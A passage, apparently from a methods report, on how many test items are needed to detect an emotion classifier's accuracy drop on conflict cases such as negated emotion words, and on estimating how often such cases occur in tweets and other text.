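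N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a drop of 10 points, this gives:

| Accuracy, agreeing to conflict | Items needed if ρ = 0 | Items needed if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 140 |
| 65% to 55% | 373 | 262 |

Nobody knows ρ in advance, so 200 items is a sensible minimum for a classifier that starts at about 90%. With four versions of each item and ten readers per version, one emotion requires 8,000 judgements. Testing six emotions separately requires a stricter significance level, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% level by six raises the 140 items to 216 per emotion, or about 52,000 judgements in all.

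Common sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer here because they assume two independent groups of texts. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% at a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 requires 1,028 items. Three of the five tools and formulas he compares give only 515 if the user multiplies the result by 1 − ρ to correct for the pairing.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which twenty variations on a stolen diary are not. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighbouring models on a large benchmark and found that it was too small to reliably separate the models in four of the pairs. When he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to six. An emotion test should therefore cover several topics for each emotion. Keeman's vignettes about grief, for example, cover bereavement, ruined careers and break-ups.

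Card and colleagues suggest estimating the required number by simulation, which can account for shared topics. The tester generates thousands of artificial datasets with the expected drop and counts how often the test detects it. Card and colleagues also warn that studies that are too small tend to overestimate the differences they find.

### How often do conflict cases occur in use?

A classifier can fail most conflict cases and still do well in practice if they are rare. With c as the share of conflict cases in the texts it receives,

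overall accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on other texts + c × accuracy on conflict cases.

The table compares two invented classifiers. One relies heavily on emotion words, and the other is slightly worse on ordinary texts but much better on conflicts.

| Share of conflict cases | 95% on other texts, 30% on conflicts | 92% on other texts, 85% on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| 12.6% | 86.8% | 91.1% |
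| 30% | 75.5% | 89.9% |

The two are equally accurate at a conflict rate of 5.2%. Below that, the classifier that relies on keywords makes fewer errors.

No one seems to have published a count of all kinds of conflict in ordinary text. Of Strohm and Klinger's test tweets, 12.6% contained a negation. That is an upper limit for conflicts due to explicit negation in those tweets, because the negation often applies to a word other than the emotion keyword.

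For a rough lower estimate, suppose that a negation affects the next two words and that emotion words appear at random positions. *Semi-supervised emotion lexicon expansion with label propagation and specialized word embeddings* reports an average of 1.09 emotion words per tweet in the Hashtag Emotion Corpus, and the emotion tweets that Chavan and colleagues used averaged 19 words. A negation would then affect an emotion word about 11% of the time, so about 1.4% of tweets would contain a negated emotion word. The true share is probably higher, since people don't place "not" at random. The two classifiers are equal at 5.2%, which lies between the two estimates, so we can't tell from these figures which would do better on such tweets.

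Negation is only one source of conflict. Wilson and colleagues say that positive and negative words quite often express no sentiment in context. One of their news examples is "Trust" in the name of an environmental organisation, which a word spotter using Plutchik's eight emotions would count as an emotion. They add that a word like "fever" is unlikely to express a sentiment in a medical text. The conflict rate in news or medical notes may therefore be quite different from the rate in tweets.

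Text without emotion words could matter more than conflicts. About a third of the tweets in the Hashtag Emotion Corpus contain no emotion word from the NRC lexicon. A classifier that is right on 95% of the other tweets but only 40% of these would score about 77%, even with no conflict cases at all. (The lexicon misses some emotion words, so the real share of keyword-free tweets is probably lower.)

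Anyone who plans to use a classifier can measure the conflict rate. If readers find 15 conflict cases in 500 texts drawn at random from actual use, the rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That is below 5.2%, so the classifier that relies on keywords would probably make fewer errors on those texts. It could still be the wrong choice if errors on conflict cases do more harm than other errors, for example if a complaints system treats every customer who writes "I am not furious any more" as angry.
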